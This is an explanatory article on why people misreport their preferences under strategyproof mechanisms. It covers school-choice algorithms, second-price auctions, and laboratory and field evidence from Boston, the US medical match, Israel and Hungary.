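# Why people misreport their preferences when honesty is the best strategy

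## What does it mean for honesty to be the best strategy?

Many institutions distribute things by asking people what they want. School districts collect ranked lists of schools from families, and auctioneers collect bids. The National Resident Matching Program (NRMP), which matches graduates of American medical schools with their first jobs, collects rankings from the graduates and the hospitals. Economists use the term "mechanism" for the fixed rule that turns these reports into an outcome, which is who gets what and, where money changes hands, who pays how much.

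Li (2024) recounts in *Designing Simple Mechanisms* that theorists first treated mechanisms as metaphors for ordinary economic life. On that reading, nobody has to understand the rules because nobody faces them. That changed in the 1990s, when economists designed auctions for radio spectrum and rebuilt the NRMP's algorithm, and participants had actual rules to read and forms to fill in.

A report is whatever a participant submits, such as a bid or a ranking. A misreport is a report that differs from her preferences over outcomes, whether by mistake or on purpose. The word does not imply dishonesty, and an "honest" report here is simply one that matches her preferences. Some mechanisms reward misreports, but many people also misreport under mechanisms that never do, which has puzzled economists since the 1980s.

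A dominant strategy is a way of acting that is at least as good as any other, whatever the other participants do. A mechanism is strategyproof if reporting one's true preferences is a dominant strategy. Write f for the mechanism, P for a participant's true preferences, P′ for any other report she could submit, Q for the reports of everybody else, and u for the value she puts on what she gets. The mechanism is strategyproof for her if, whatever her true preferences P are,

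u(f(P, Q)) ≥ u(f(P′, Q)) for every P′ and every Q.

Whatever everyone else reports, she does at least as well by reporting P as by reporting anything else. Because this holds for every Q, she doesn't need to predict what the others will submit or judge whether they are honest or sensible. She may still get her last choice under a strategyproof rule, which guarantees only that no other report would have got her something better.

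### An auction and a queue

In a sealed-bid second-price auction, everyone submits one bid in secret, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the object is worth 40 dollars to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is 30, she wins and pays 30 whether she bids 40 or 50. If the highest rival bid is 45, a bid of 40 loses, while a bid of 50 wins but makes her pay 45 for an object worth 40. If the highest rival bid is 37, a bid of 35 loses, and she misses the gain of 3 she would have made by bidding 40. Her bid determines whether she wins but not the price she pays, so she can do no better than to bid exactly 40. If winners paid their own bids, a bid of 40 could never earn her anything, and she would have to guess how far below 40 to bid. The economist William Vickrey, who proposed the second-price rule in 1961, recommended it because it spares bidders this guesswork.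 Li quotes him as writing that each bidder could attend to what the article was worth to her "at a considerable saving in mental strain".

Serial dictatorship works much like a queue. Participants come up in a fixed order, and each receives her favourite of what is left. If everyone submits a list beforehand and a computer works through the order, the rule is strategyproof because a participant's list doesn't affect what the people ahead of her take, and the computer uses it only to pick for her when her turn comes. Fack, Grenet and He (2019), in *Beyond Truth-Telling*, count New York City's exam schools and Romania's secondary schools among the systems that amount to this rule, because all the schools in each system rank applicants by the same index of grades or test scores.

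### Three students and three schools

Things get harder when schools rank students differently. A district may give priority at each school to children who live nearby or have a sibling there, so a child can rank high at one school and low at another. For example, a district might have three students and three schools, X, Y and Z, with one seat each.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
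| Ana's preferences | X | Y | Z |
| Ben's preferences | X | Z | Y |
| Cy's preferences | Y | X | Z |
| Priority at X | Cy | Ben | Ana |
| Priority at Y | Ana | Cy | Ben |
| Priority at Z | Ana | Ben | Cy |

Immediate acceptance is also called the Boston mechanism, after the city that used it until 2005. *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism* (Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues, 2006) describes the steps. In the first round, each school considers only the students who ranked it first and permanently assigns them its seats in order of priority. In the second round, each school with seats left considers the unassigned students who ranked it second, and so on down the lists.

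Suppose all three students are honest. Ana and Ben both ask for X, which admits Ben because he has priority over her there. Cy asks for Y and gets it. In the second round Ana asks for Y, her second choice. She has the highest priority there, but it is already full, so she ends up at Z, her last choice. If she had dishonestly ranked Y first, she would have been admitted there in the first round instead of Cy.

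Deferred acceptance (DA), which the mathematicians David Gale and Lloyd Shapley published in 1962, differs only in that acceptances are tentative until the end. Each student applies to her first choice. Each school keeps the applicants with the highest priority, up to its number of seats, and rejects the rest, who then apply to the next school on their lists. That school compares them with the students it is already holding, and may reject some of those students in favor of the new applicants. The process stops when no school rejects anyone.

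With honest lists, DA begins the same way. X holds Ben and rejects Ana, and Y holds Cy. But when Ana applies to Y, Y drops Cy for her. Cy then applies to X, where he outranks Ben, and Ben moves on to Z. Ana ends up at Y, Cy at X and Ben at Z. If Ana instead ranks Y first, Y holds her from the start and the result is the same.

Ranking Y first can hurt Ana under DA, though it has looked harmless so far. Suppose Ben submits the list Z-X-Y. If Ana is honest, she applies to X, has no rival there and keeps her place. If she ranks Y first, she displaces Cy at Y and never applies to X, so she misses a place she could have had at her favourite school.

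| What Ana gets | Honest list (X-Y-Z) | Y ranked first (Y-X-Z) |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate acceptance, Ben submits X-Z-Y | Z | Y |
| Immediate acceptance, Ben submits Z-X-Y | X | Y |
| DA, Ben submits X-Z-Y | Y | Y |
| DA, Ben submits Z-X-Y | X | Y |

Under immediate acceptance, which list is better for Ana depends on Ben's list, which she cannot see. Under DA, the honest list is never worse. Intuitively, a rejection at X does not hurt her chances at Y, because her priority there is the same whether she applies on the first day or later. But one application can set off a chain of displacements, as Ana's did, and such a chain could conceivably come back to hurt her. Dubins and Freedman in 1981 and Roth in 1982 proved that this never happens, at least for the side that makes the applications.

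Which side proposes has mattered in practice. Rees-Jones and Shorrer (2023), in *Behavioral Economics in Education Market Design*, describe how the administrators of the medical match arrived at essentially the same procedure by trial and error a decade before Gale and Shapley, but with the hospitals proposing. That version is not strategyproof for students, although its administrators claimed that it was. The redesign of the 1990s had the students propose instead. The modern algorithm also has to place couples together, so the proof that it is strategyproof no longer holds exactly. Li cites simulations in which an applicant's chance of being able to gain by misreporting was about 1 in 10,000.

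Top trading cycles (TTC) is another strategyproof rule. Each student points to her favourite school, and each school points to its highest-priority student. Every student on a cycle gets the school she points to, and the process repeats with the remaining students and schools. With honest lists, Ana points to X, X to Cy, Cy to Y and Y to Ana. Ana and Cy in effect swap priorities and both get their first choices, while Ben goes to Z even though he has higher priority than Ana at X.

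### Best, but only weakly

Economists call honesty weakly dominant because the inequality uses ≥ rather than >. No misreport does better than honesty, but many do exactly as well. For example, Ana's misreport under DA changes nothing when Ben is honest. In the auction, bidding 50 instead of 40 matters only if the highest rival bid falls between the two.

In school admissions, the most common harmless misreport is probably an omission. An applicant with a low exam score may leave out a highly selective school that she would love to attend because she believes, based on last year's cutoff, that she has no chance. Fack and colleagues call this skipping the impossible. The omission is harmless unless she is wrong about her chances, in which case she may miss out on a place at the school. *Allocating Students to Schools* (Che, Grenet and He, 2025) gives two conditions that make a full honest list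 the only sensible report: listing a school must have no drawback, and the student must have some chance at every school. Admission by lottery comes closer to meeting the second condition than admission by exam score, because applicants often know their scores before they fill in the form.

A misreport is payoff-relevant if it changes the outcome the participant receives. A rule can have many misreports but few payoff-relevant ones, so counting misreports is different from counting losses. The incentive to be honest can also be weak, because honesty is only guaranteed to do at least as well as misreporting. Someone who is nearly certain that her choice of list won't affect her outcome has little reason, as far as the outcome goes, to prefer the honest list.

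### What a short form does to the guarantee

The proof that DA is strategyproof assumes that a student can list every school she would accept, but many application forms cap the number. New York City students could list 12 of about 500 programmes when *Constrained School Choice* (Haeringer and Klijn, 2008) analysed such caps. About a quarter of students listed all 12, which suggests that the cap affected many of them. Applicants to Paris high schools can list 8 schools, while a district offers 10 to 17, according to Che and colleagues. In Chile, college applicants can list 10 of some 1,400 programmes.

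A cap on how many schools a student can list removes the dominant strategy. Suppose Ana's form has a single line. If Ben writes X and Cy writes Y, she should write Y, since writing X leaves her with no school. If Ben writes Z, she should write X. So she has to guess what Ben will do. With one-line forms, DA and immediate acceptance work the same way, because neither reaches a second round. A few more lines make the problem milder but don't remove it. A student still has to use some of her lines on safe schools, and which schools are safe depends on what everybody else does.

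Part of the guarantee still holds when the length of the list is capped. Haeringer and Klijn prove that under DA or TTC, a student can never lose by ranking the schools she lists in her true order, whichever schools she chooses. Ranking the listed schools by preference is therefore still sound advice under a cap, but simply listing one's favourites is not. Charging for extra choices has a similar effect. Hungary lets university applicants list as many programmes as they wish but, according to Fack and colleagues, charged about ten euros for each one after the third, so an honest list of more than three programmes cost money.

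### Why designers wanted the guarantee

Boston's families had good reason to rank schools strategically under immediate acceptance. The school district's guide for 2004 suggested that parents who wanted a better chance at their "first choice" should "consider choosing less popular schools". A parents' group in the west of the city recommended either doing that or ranking a popular school first and a safe one second.

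Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues looked for one mistake, which was ranking an overdemanded school second. A school is overdemanded if more students rank it first than it has seats. Under immediate acceptance, such a school fills up in the first round, so anyone who ranks it second wastes that choice. Many parents evidently understood this about the Lyndon, a sought-after elementary school with 50 places, since 151 families ranked it first and only 45 ranked it second. Yet of the 15,135 students in the main analysis, 2,910 had two overdemanded schools at the top of their lists. Of these, 782 ended up with no assignment, and 63 of the 782 would have had a place at some school on their list if they had left out the second one. That number is not large, but it is a lower bound, because it includes only students hurt by one mistake that is visible in the data, and only those whom one particular correction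 would have helped.

Under the old system, the headline figure was that between 77% and 86% of students, depending on the grade, received the school they had ranked first. That figure counts a family as a success even if it gave up on its favourite and put a safe school first, so it doesn't show how many students got the school they most wanted.

The Boston School Committee voted for deferred acceptance (DA) in July 2005. A community task force had first recommended top trading cycles (TTC), but the superintendent, Thomas Payzant, noted the argument that families should not be able to trade a priority such as having a sibling at a school. He said the most compelling reason for DA was that families could list their true choices without endangering their chance of a place. He added that a strategyproof rule "levels the playing field" for parents who strategize badly or not at all. District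 staff could also finally give parents short, correct advice.

Pathak and Sönmez formalized the fairness argument in *Leveling the Playing Field* (2008). In their model of the Boston mechanism, some students report honestly and others play a best response, and the honest students in effect lose priority to the sophisticated ones. However, in *Playing on a Level Field* (2020), Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm found that many honest students do better under the Boston mechanism than under DA, and many sophisticated students do worse. They studied large random markets in which many students share the same priority level, as they do in most districts. A safer claim is that under DA, a family gains nothing from knowing how to game the system.

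Boston's officials also hoped to learn from honest lists which schools families really want, so that the district could plan accordingly. Weak dominance undermines this hope the most, because an applicant who leaves out a school she cannot get into does herself no harm but makes that school look less popular than it is.

### How anyone can tell

These benefits depend on what people submit, and a list alone does not show whether it is honest. Rees-Jones and Shorrer point out that identifying a mistake requires knowing a person's true preferences, which differ from person to person and which researchers usually cannot observe. For example, a family that ranks an unpopular school first may simply like it.

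Researchers using real admissions data look for reports that make no sense under any plausible preferences. The Boston mistake is one example, though it occurs under a rule that is not strategyproof. The best-known example under strategyproof rules comes from university admissions in Israel and Hungary, where applicants can list the same degree programme twice, once with a scholarship and once without. Li treats ranking the unfunded version higher as an unambiguous mistake, since the scholarship is worth thousands of euros. This test detects only one kind of misreport. Surveys that ask applicants whether they ranked their true favourites first can detect more kinds, but they depend on the applicants' memory and candour.

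Laboratory experiments can avoid this problem by inducing preferences, which means paying participants different amounts for different outcomes. Someone in Ana's position might receive 15 dollars if the mechanism assigns her to X, 10 for Y and 5 for Z. The experimenter then knows that the honest list is X-Y-Z and can compare it with the list she submits. Kagel and colleagues did this with auctions in 1987. As Li describes the design, each bidder learned what a virtual prize was worth to her in dollars, and the winner received that value in cash minus the price, so the experimenters could see any gap between a bidder's value and her bid.

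The method assumes that subjects in the session care only about the payments. A bidder who enjoys winning for its own sake, or an applicant who hates being turned down, has preferences that the payments leave out, so what the experimenter records as a misreport may accurately reflect what that person wants.

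## How often do people misreport in the laboratory?

In the autumn of 2002, students at the University of Michigan competed in groups of 36 for 36 places at seven imaginary schools. Chen and Sönmez (2006), in *School choice*, paid each student according to the school she got: 16 dollars for her favourite, then 13, 11, 9, 7 and 5, and 2 dollars for her least favourite. Two of the schools were small, and most students had one of them as their favourite. Every student also had priority at one "district school", where DA and TTC guaranteed her a place if she didn't get into a school she ranked higher. She knew only her own payments and had 15 minutes to submit one ranking of the schools.

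Each of the 432 students faced only one rule. Half had the payments just described, and the other half had payments drawn at random, so their tastes overlapped less. The table gives the share of honest lists, and each figure is based on 72 students.

| | Overlapping tastes | Random tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate acceptance | 14% | 28% |
| DA | 72% | 56% |
| TTC | 50% | 43% |

Chen and Sönmez counted a list under DA or TTC as honest if it ranked schools truthfully down to the district school, because nothing below that point could affect the result. Under immediate acceptance they generally required the whole list to be truthful. This exaggerates the difference between the rules somewhat, but probably doesn't account for the 58-point gap between DA and immediate acceptance. Students did respond to incentives. Under immediate acceptance, 71% got the school they had ranked first, but only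 28.5% got the school that paid them most. Boston's old headline figure also relied on reported first choices, but in the experiment the researchers knew the students' true favourites.

Still, 36% of students misreported under DA and 53% under TTC, though they had nothing to gain from it under either mechanism. In the version where students' tastes overlapped, 20 students misreported under DA, and 17 of them ranked a small school below its true place, which might have been sensible under immediate acceptance.

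### Why later figures vary so much

Freer, Klein and Ortega (2026), in *Experimental School Choice with Parents*, list about 30 experiments in this tradition, with honest shares under DA ranging from 16% to above 90%. Both ends of that range need some care. The 16% matches a result in Guillen and Veszteg's *Strategy-proofness in experimental matching markets* (2019), but that result comes from a reversed version of DA in which an honest list was a mistake. Under ordinary DA, they found that 68% were honest. The top figure looks more like a TTC result than a DA one. Guillen and Veszteg report that in the three-school markets of Pais and Pintér's *School Choice and Information* (2006), between 87% and 96% of participants were honest under TTC and between 67% and 82% under DA. The spread under DA alone is still wide, since only 18% were honest in one of Freer and colleagues' own groups.

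People tend to report less honestly when they have more schools to rank. Klijn et al. (2019) cite experiments by Chen and Kesten in which 75% of reports were honest with four schools and 47% with six. Part of this difference may arise because random answers are less likely to match the honest order on a longer list. The chance is one in 6 with three schools and one in 5,040 with seven. The honest share also depends on what experimenters count as honest. Freer and colleagues required all seven schools to be in exactly the right order, while Chen and Sönmez accepted any order below the district school, so their figures aren't directly comparable.

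What people know about each other also affects how often they misreport, although in theory it shouldn't under a strategyproof rule. Pais and Pintér found that participants were much more likely to be honest when they lacked information about the others. Someone who knows that her favourite school is popular may try to strategize, even though it can't help her. Information can also change which rule produces more honest lists. When Chen, Liang and Sönmez (2016), in *School choice under complete information*, repeated the 2006 set-up but gave participants full information, TTC produced more honest lists than DA, the reverse of the original result. The finding that people misreport more under immediate acceptance than under either strategyproof rule has held up much better than the ranking of DA and TTC.

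### Parents in the laboratory

Nearly all of these experiments used university students, who don't usually apply to schools on behalf of children. Freer and colleagues recruited 324 parents from around Colchester in England, along with 216 students for comparison. Groups of 18 competed for 18 places at seven schools. Each participant's favourite school paid 55 pounds, and the others paid 40, 30, 20, 10, 5 and 2. Participants saw how many places each school had, how many people had priority over them there, and how many had it as their favourite.

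One third of the parents faced DA, and only 26% of them submitted the honest list, the same share as among students with the same payments. The other parents faced one of two newer rules that are not strategyproof. The first starts from the DA result and lets some students move up, even though this overrides some priorities. The second ignores priorities and minimizes the sum of everyone's ranks. The honest shares were 29% under the first and 23% under the second, so the parents appear to have treated all three rules much alike. Under all three, they demoted schools that looked out of reach and promoted popular ones.

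Freer and colleagues doubt that confusion explains this, because 88% of parents passed a comprehension quiz. But the quiz tested whether parents understood the steps of the procedure. The DA question described Peter and Mary applying to the same school in the first round and asked whether Peter, who has higher priority, is certain to end up there. He isn't, because a later applicant may displace him. A parent can answer that correctly and still believe she should rank a safe school first.

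A more telling test is whether people ranked their favourite school first when it was safe, meaning that their priority was high enough to guarantee them a place. Failing to do so is an obvious mistake. Under DA, only 1 of 24 parents in this position made it, compared with 16 of 48 students. The numbers are small, but a gap that large is unlikely to be chance. Parents and students misreported equally often overall, but parents made this obvious mistake less often.

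Most misreports under DA did not change which school the parent got. Of 108 parents, 80 misreported, and 14 of those (about one in six) got a different school as a result. All 14 did worse than they would have with an honest list, by an average of 2.4 places. Falling from first choice to third cost 25 pounds. Misreports that affected the payoff were more common under the other two rules, at 27% and 47% of all parents, compared with 13% under DA. Many of the misreports under DA probably did no harm because they only moved down schools that the parent could not have got anyway.

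### Ranking schools in reverse

A participant may report honestly without seeing that honesty is best. If she has no idea what to do, she may copy the order in the payment table, and under DA she will then play the dominant strategy by accident.

Guillen and Veszteg designed a way to tell these cases apart. They changed DA and TTC only by having the computer read each list from the bottom. Suppose Ana, who prefers X to Y to Z, submits X-Y-Z under reversed DA. The computer applies to Z for her first, and if Z keeps her, she never gets a chance at X. To apply in her preferred order, she has to submit Z-Y-X. This reversed list is her dominant strategy for the same reason that the honest list is dominant under ordinary DA. The instructions differed by only a few words, mainly "lowest" in place of "highest".

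The 209 participants were students at Waseda University in Tokyo. Each competed with three computers for places at four schools and submitted one list. The favourite school paid 1,000 yen, about 9 dollars, and the last choice paid 50.

| | Played the dominant strategy | Ranked schools in true order |
|---|---|---|
| DA | 68% | 68% |
| Reversed DA | 16% | 31% |
| TTC | 46% | 46% |
| Reversed TTC | 26% | 22% |

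Under reversed DA, ranking the schools in their true order was a mistake, but almost twice as many people did this as found the right answer. Guillen and Veszteg estimate that about half of the honest lists under the ordinary rules come from people following a default.

16% is probably too low as an estimate of how many people understood ordinary DA. People expect a ranked list to start with the favourite, so a participant who misses one word of the reversed rules will get everything backwards. Someone might also see why honesty is best under DA and still fail to work out the reversed version. Guillen and Veszteg respond that participants solved a worked example about as often under the reversed rules as under the ordinary ones (71% against 64% for DA). This is some reassurance, but an example with its steps laid out doesn't require anyone to choose a strategy against habit.

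Their other results don't depend on the reversal and are harder to dismiss. Only 2 of the 56 people under ordinary TTC solved the example, yet 26 submitted the honest list, so most of those 26 can't have chosen it by working through the procedure. Afterwards, 61% of all participants said they would reconsider their choice if they knew each computer's favourite school, although that information is irrelevant when a dominant strategy exists. Among those who had played the dominant strategy, 49% said this. Only 14 of the 209 participants both played the dominant strategy and answered three follow-up questions in a way that fits the theory.

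Under a strategyproof rule, a participant who reports honestly only by default still gets the best school she could have got. This favours strategyproof rules, because under immediate acceptance the same default can get her a worse school, and 14% to 28% of Chen and Sönmez's students reported honestly there too. But honesty by default may not last when circumstances change. In a TTC experiment by Guillen and Hakimov (2017), 85% of participants were honest when they were told that their computer opponents were honest. Only 31% were also honest in a second task, where they had partial information about opponents who might be misreporting. Participants who understood the rule would have been honest in both tasks, because honesty is the best strategy under TTC whatever opponents do.

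Honest reporting can be a default only if people have a ranking to copy. Freer and colleagues displayed the schools in order of payment, so participants could copy the honest list without thinking. A real family has to work out its own ranking first, so laboratory figures may overstate how often people report honestly under the same rules outside the laboratory.

### Bidding too much

Auctions let experimenters see how far people depart from honesty as well as how often. In the sealed-bid second-price auctions that Kagel, Harstad and Levin ran in 1987, prices averaged about 11% above the level that honest bids would have produced. Kagel and Levin (1993) later found that in auctions with five bidders, roughly two thirds of bids were above the bidder's value, and only about a quarter matched it. Hardly anyone bid too little. (Bidders did much better in clock auctions, where the price rises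 until they drop out.)

Kagel and colleagues suspected that people overbid under the illusion that a higher bid improves their chance of winning at no cost, because the winner pays somebody else's bid. An overbidder loses money only when she wins and the second-highest bid is above her value, which may not happen often enough for her to learn much.

To see why, suppose that a bidder values the prize at 80 dollars and bids 84. Her four rivals bid honestly, and each of their values is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 dollars. In about 41 auctions out of 100, the highest rival bid is below 80, so she wins and pays the same price as if she had bid 80. In about 50, it is above 84 and she loses either way. The extra 4 dollars changes the result only in the remaining 9, which she wins at an average loss of about 2 dollars. From her point of view, she wins about 50 auctions instead of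 about 41 and makes money on most of them.

### Does practice help?

Chen and Sönmez let their students play only once, because real applicants usually apply once. Most experimenters who had people play DA many times found some improvement. In Ding and Schotter (2019), which used three schools, the share of honest lists rose from 65% to 77% over 20 rounds. In Bó and Hakimov (2020), which used eight schools and also ran 20 rounds, it rose from 38% in the first five rounds to 56% in the last five.

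In one of Chen and Kesten's experiments, with six schools, practice made people less honest. They may still have been learning, since they knew everyone's preferences and priorities, and almost all of their lists were best responses to what the others did. Someone whom a school has rejected in round after round loses nothing by leaving it out of her top choices. She has learned which misreports are harmless, but not that honesty is always safe.

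Feedback under DA has the same weakness as feedback in an auction. When five misreports out of six change nothing, as among the Colchester parents, most people who misreport will see no reason to stop. Even those who miss out on a better school may not find out, because the result doesn't show what another list would have produced. Rees-Jones and Shorrer conclude from the laboratory evidence as a whole that misreporting persists despite advice, training and experience.

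Experience from outside the laboratory doesn't seem to stop people from misreporting either. Garratt, Walker and Wooders (2012) ran second-price auctions with people who had traded extensively on eBay. Unlike inexperienced bidders, who tend to bid too much, these bidders bid too little about as often as too much. But they were no more likely to bid honestly, and only about a fifth of their bids matched their values.

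### Small stakes and an unfamiliar task

A sceptic could say that these results show only how people behave with a few dollars at stake and half an hour to learn a strange procedure. In Chen and Sönmez's main version, the best school was worth 14 dollars more than the worst. Many participants may have reasonably decided not to study the instructions closely.

Freer and colleagues tested part of this by halving the payments for one group of students. Of these, 18% were honest, against 26% of the students with full payments. The sceptic would expect a difference in this direction, but it could easily be chance. Obvious mistakes were more common at full stakes, where 10 of 24 students with a safe favourite made one, against 6 of 24 at half stakes. However, doubling a prize from about 27 pounds to 55 is a weak test of what people would do with a child's schooling at stake.

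The complaint about novelty applies less to the parents. Most had at least one child who had finished primary school, so many had presumably ranked real schools before. Yet they were no more honest than the students. Their experience may even have encouraged misreporting, if they had picked up habits from other admissions systems or from other parents, such as never wasting a top choice on a school their child is unlikely to get into.

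Experiments also leave out things that might help people report honestly. Real applicants have weeks to decide, and they can read official guidance and ask people who have been through the process. But they can also get bad advice, and nobody gives them a table with their preferences already in order. The share of misreports in an experiment is therefore a poor forecast of the share in any particular school district. The experiments do show that many people misreport when their preferences are known and honesty is the best strategy, and that raising the prize to 55 pounds doesn't eliminate misreporting.

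## Do people misreport when the stakes are real, and what does it cost them?

Field studies of misreporting are few because researchers usually can't tell what real applicants prefer, whereas in experiments they set participants' preferences through a payment table. Each field study depends on some special circumstance that reveals the applicants' preferences.

### Medical students after their own match

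Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An experimental investigation of preference misrepresentation in the residency match*, gave the laboratory task to 1,714 students at 25 American medical schools. The students had recently sent their lists to the NRMP, which uses a version of DA to assign residencies, and were still waiting for the results. Each student applied to five imaginary residency programmes in a simulated market with 50 applicants and 50 places. The best programme paid a $50 gift card, and the others paid $25, $15, $10 and $7.50. The researchers said that they would use the NRMP's standard algorithm and linked to the NRMP's training materials, but gave no further explanation.

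About 23% of the students misreported. Two thirds of these listed all five programmes but in the wrong order, and the rest left at least one out. The excuse that a programme was out of reach is weaker here than in Colchester, because the simulation gave every applicant some chance at every programme. Any misreport therefore lowered a student's expected earnings. The share is smaller than the 36% that Chen and Sönmez found under DA, though their participants had seven schools to rank.

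Behaviour in this task only roughly predicts behaviour in the match. Among students who admitted misreporting to the NRMP, 33% also misreported when ranking the gift cards, compared with 23% of the others.

An earlier survey asked participants in the 2012 match about their real lists, after they had submitted them and before they learned where they would go. *Suboptimal Behavior in Strategy-Proof Mechanisms* (Rees-Jones, 2016) analysed answers from 561 of them. When asked whether they had reported the exact order of their true preferences, 17% said no. Only 5% of the participants said they had chosen their list strategically, and two people said they had made a mistake. The other 11% gave different reasons, often a partner's job or a family tie to a place.

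Many of that 11% may not have misreported. Suppose a student thinks the best training is in Boston but ranks a hospital in Ohio first because her husband works there. She may feel that her list departs from her "true preferences", but if she would rather live with her husband, the list is honest for the purposes of the match. The 5% is a safer estimate of how many people tried to game the system, though it includes only those who admitted it.

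### Turning down a scholarship

In 2014, Israel began using a version of DA for admission to its graduate programmes in psychology. Applicants rank the funded and unfunded places in a programme separately, so someone can put programme A with a scholarship first, programme B second and programme A without a scholarship third. The scholarships were worth between about 2,000 and 23,000 dollars a year for master's students, carried prestige and had no conditions. Nobody outside the matching system would see applicants' rankings.

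In *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer call a list an obvious misrepresentation if it ranks a programme's unfunded place above its funded place, or includes the unfunded place and omits the funded one. This can be detected only in lists that include an unfunded place in a programme that offers both. Of 704 such lists in 2014 and 2015, 137 (19.5%) were obvious misrepresentations, split about evenly between the two types. Those 137 were about 7% of all lists submitted.

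The organisers tried to prevent this by telling applicants in every email that false preferences could only hurt them, putting no limit on the length of lists, and having the website alert anyone who ranked only some of the places in a programme. Careless clicking is therefore an unlikely explanation, at least for the omissions.

A few applicants may really not have wanted the money. Hassidim and colleagues checked this with the 289 lists that included several programmes offering scholarships, since someone who objects to funding should object to it everywhere. Of these lists, 55 were obvious misrepresentations, and 24 of those ranked the funded place higher at one programme but not at another. A general taste for or against funding can't explain those 24, though it could explain the other 31.

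Economists have applied the same test to university admissions in the Australian state of Victoria and in Hungary. Rees-Jones and Shorrer report that across the three systems, 17% to 35% of applicants whose lists could reveal an obvious misrepresentation made one.

Hungary is the largest case, with about 100,000 applicants a year. Shorrer and Sóvágó (2018), in *Obvious Mistakes in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment*, explain that the government pays the tuition of students in funded places, which in 2013 saved them a median of 3,800 dollars over three years. The annual minimum wage was then about 4,000 dollars. The application fee depends on the number of programmes, so asking for the funded version of a programme already on the list costs nothing. They give this list as an illustration:

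| Rank | Programme | Place |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Biology, Eötvös Loránd University | Unfunded |
| 2 | Applied economics, Corvinus University | Unfunded |
| 3 | Biology, Eötvös Loránd University | Funded |
| 4 | Mathematics, Eötvös Loránd University | Funded |

If this applicant's grades are good enough for either biology place, she will get the one she has to pay for, because the algorithm tries it first. She can't get free tuition in economics, because she never asked for it.

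### Who misreports

Weaker applicants misreport more. In Israel, applicants whom no programme was willing to admit were about twice as likely as others to submit an obvious misrepresentation. Hassidim and colleagues also cite the NRMP's 2015 survey, in which 5% of final-year students at American medical schools said they had ranked programmes by their chances of getting in. Among independent applicants, a generally weaker group that includes graduates of foreign medical schools, 17% said so.

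These people might misreport because they reason less well or because they expect to be turned down. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in admissions records, but Rees-Jones and Skowronek randomly assigned exam scores to the medical students in their experiment. Misreporting ranged from 14% in the second-highest tenth of assigned scores to 29% in the second-lowest. Students who did worse on a test of logical reasoning also misreported more, whatever score they were assigned, so the results support both explanations.

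Hassidim and colleagues found a stronger effect of position when they reanalysed an experiment by Li. Groups of four ranked the same four cash prizes under serial dictatorship, after each participant had privately learned a random priority score from 1 to 10. By their estimate, the same person was 37 percentage points more likely to misreport with a score of 1 than with a score of 10, though her reasoning ability can't have changed between rounds. Overconfidence may encourage honesty. Medical students who overrated their own performance were more often honest, other things being equal, perhaps because they assumed they had a chance at the best programmes.

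Shorrer and Sóvágó observed the same effect in real admissions after a budget cut in Hungary. In 2012 the government sharply reduced the number of funded places in business and economics, law and the social sciences, and left most other fields alone. Obvious misrepresentations in the affected fields more than quadrupled compared with the others. Shorrer and Sóvágó also compared programmes within the same list, using lists from before the cut, and found that applicants made more of these mistakes where funded places were harder to get. A general inability to follow the rules would not produce that pattern, because it would affect every programme on the list.

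Surprisingly, Hungarian applicants from better-off families made obvious mistakes more often, other things being equal. This may be because the test detects only mistakes about money, which matters less to the rich. The result doesn't show that they also misreport more about which programme they want.

The evidence on whether men or women misreport more is inconsistent. In the medical students' paid task, the misreporting rate was 8 percentage points higher among women than among men. In the 2012 survey, though, men more often said they had been strategic (7% against 4%), and in Israel the proportions of men and women among the misreporters matched those in the general population.

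### Asking applicants what they wanted

Surveys can reveal misreports unrelated to scholarships. Rees-Jones and Shorrer describe two studies that compared what applicants said they wanted with the lists they submitted. In one, Larroucau and Rios asked university applicants in Chile which programme they would choose if they could get in anywhere. Among the 90% who had not filled every line on the form, only 43% had ranked that programme first.

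The 57% figure from Chile mostly shows that a short list doesn't include everything a student wants, even when she had room to write more. It doesn't show that 57% misunderstood the rules. The question invited people to ignore their exam scores, and a student who names medicine at the best university but leaves it off her list may know that her score is too low. Larroucau and Rios found that students tended to omit programmes where their chances were poor.

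Chen and Pereyra studied Mexico City, where a form of serial dictatorship assigns places at public high schools. Their survey asked students what kind of university they hoped to attend, and they assumed that anyone who wanted the national university, UNAM, would most want one of its selective high schools. One fifth of these students ranked a non-UNAM school first. The assumption is weak, because a student could want UNAM at 18 and a school near home at 15. However, students in Mexico City submit their lists before taking the exam that decides their priority. They have to guess whether they could get into a school, so leaving it off the list is riskier than it is where applicants already know their scores.

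People seem to under-report their own misreporting in surveys. Hassidim and colleagues telephoned applicants after Israel's 2015 match and compared their answers with the lists they had submitted. Of the 53 people who had submitted an obvious misrepresentation, only 29 admitted it. Of the 230 who hadn't, 12 said they had. This is a reason to treat the 5% in the American survey as low.

The two methods also identified largely different people. In the same telephone survey, 59 of 292 respondents said they had moved some programme up or down from its true place, but only 18 of these had submitted an obvious misrepresentation. Together, the methods identified roughly a third of the respondents, compared with about 20% for each alone.

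### What the misreports cost

To see whether an applicant lost a scholarship by misreporting, researchers can correct her list, keep everyone else's the same and rerun the algorithm. But they don't know where she would have ranked the funded place. When Hassidim and colleagues moved it to just above the unfunded place in the same programme, they found that 3 of 130 misreporters would have received a scholarship. The number rose to 10 when they moved it to the top of the list. The second figure is probably too high, because it rests on the assumption that applicants would have ranked that scholarship above every other programme.

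Those bounds amount to 2% and 8% of the obvious misrepresentations in Israel. Rees-Jones and Shorrer give the corresponding ranges as 1% to 20% in Victoria and 12% to 19% in Hungary. Most of the obvious misrepresentations were therefore harmless in all three systems, as were most of the misreports among the Colchester parents.

In Israel, a payoff-relevant misreport cost more than 5,000 dollars on average. For Hungary, *Dominated Choices in a Strategically Simple College Admissions Environment* (Shorrer and Sóvágó, 2023) puts the average at 6,600 dollars. Its 2018 draft put it at 3,000 to 3,500, and Rees-Jones and Shorrer also give a figure of just over 3,000. Even the lower Hungarian estimates amount to most of a year's pay at the minimum wage.

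In Hungary, each obvious misrepresentation cost an average of about 800 to 1,200 dollars, counting the harmless ones. This estimate multiplies the published loss by the chance of incurring it. The same calculation for Israel gives roughly 100 to 400 dollars. Neither estimate includes any other kind of misreport. Nobody can put a dollar figure on the loss to an applicant who ended up at her second-favourite programme because she was afraid to list her favourite first.

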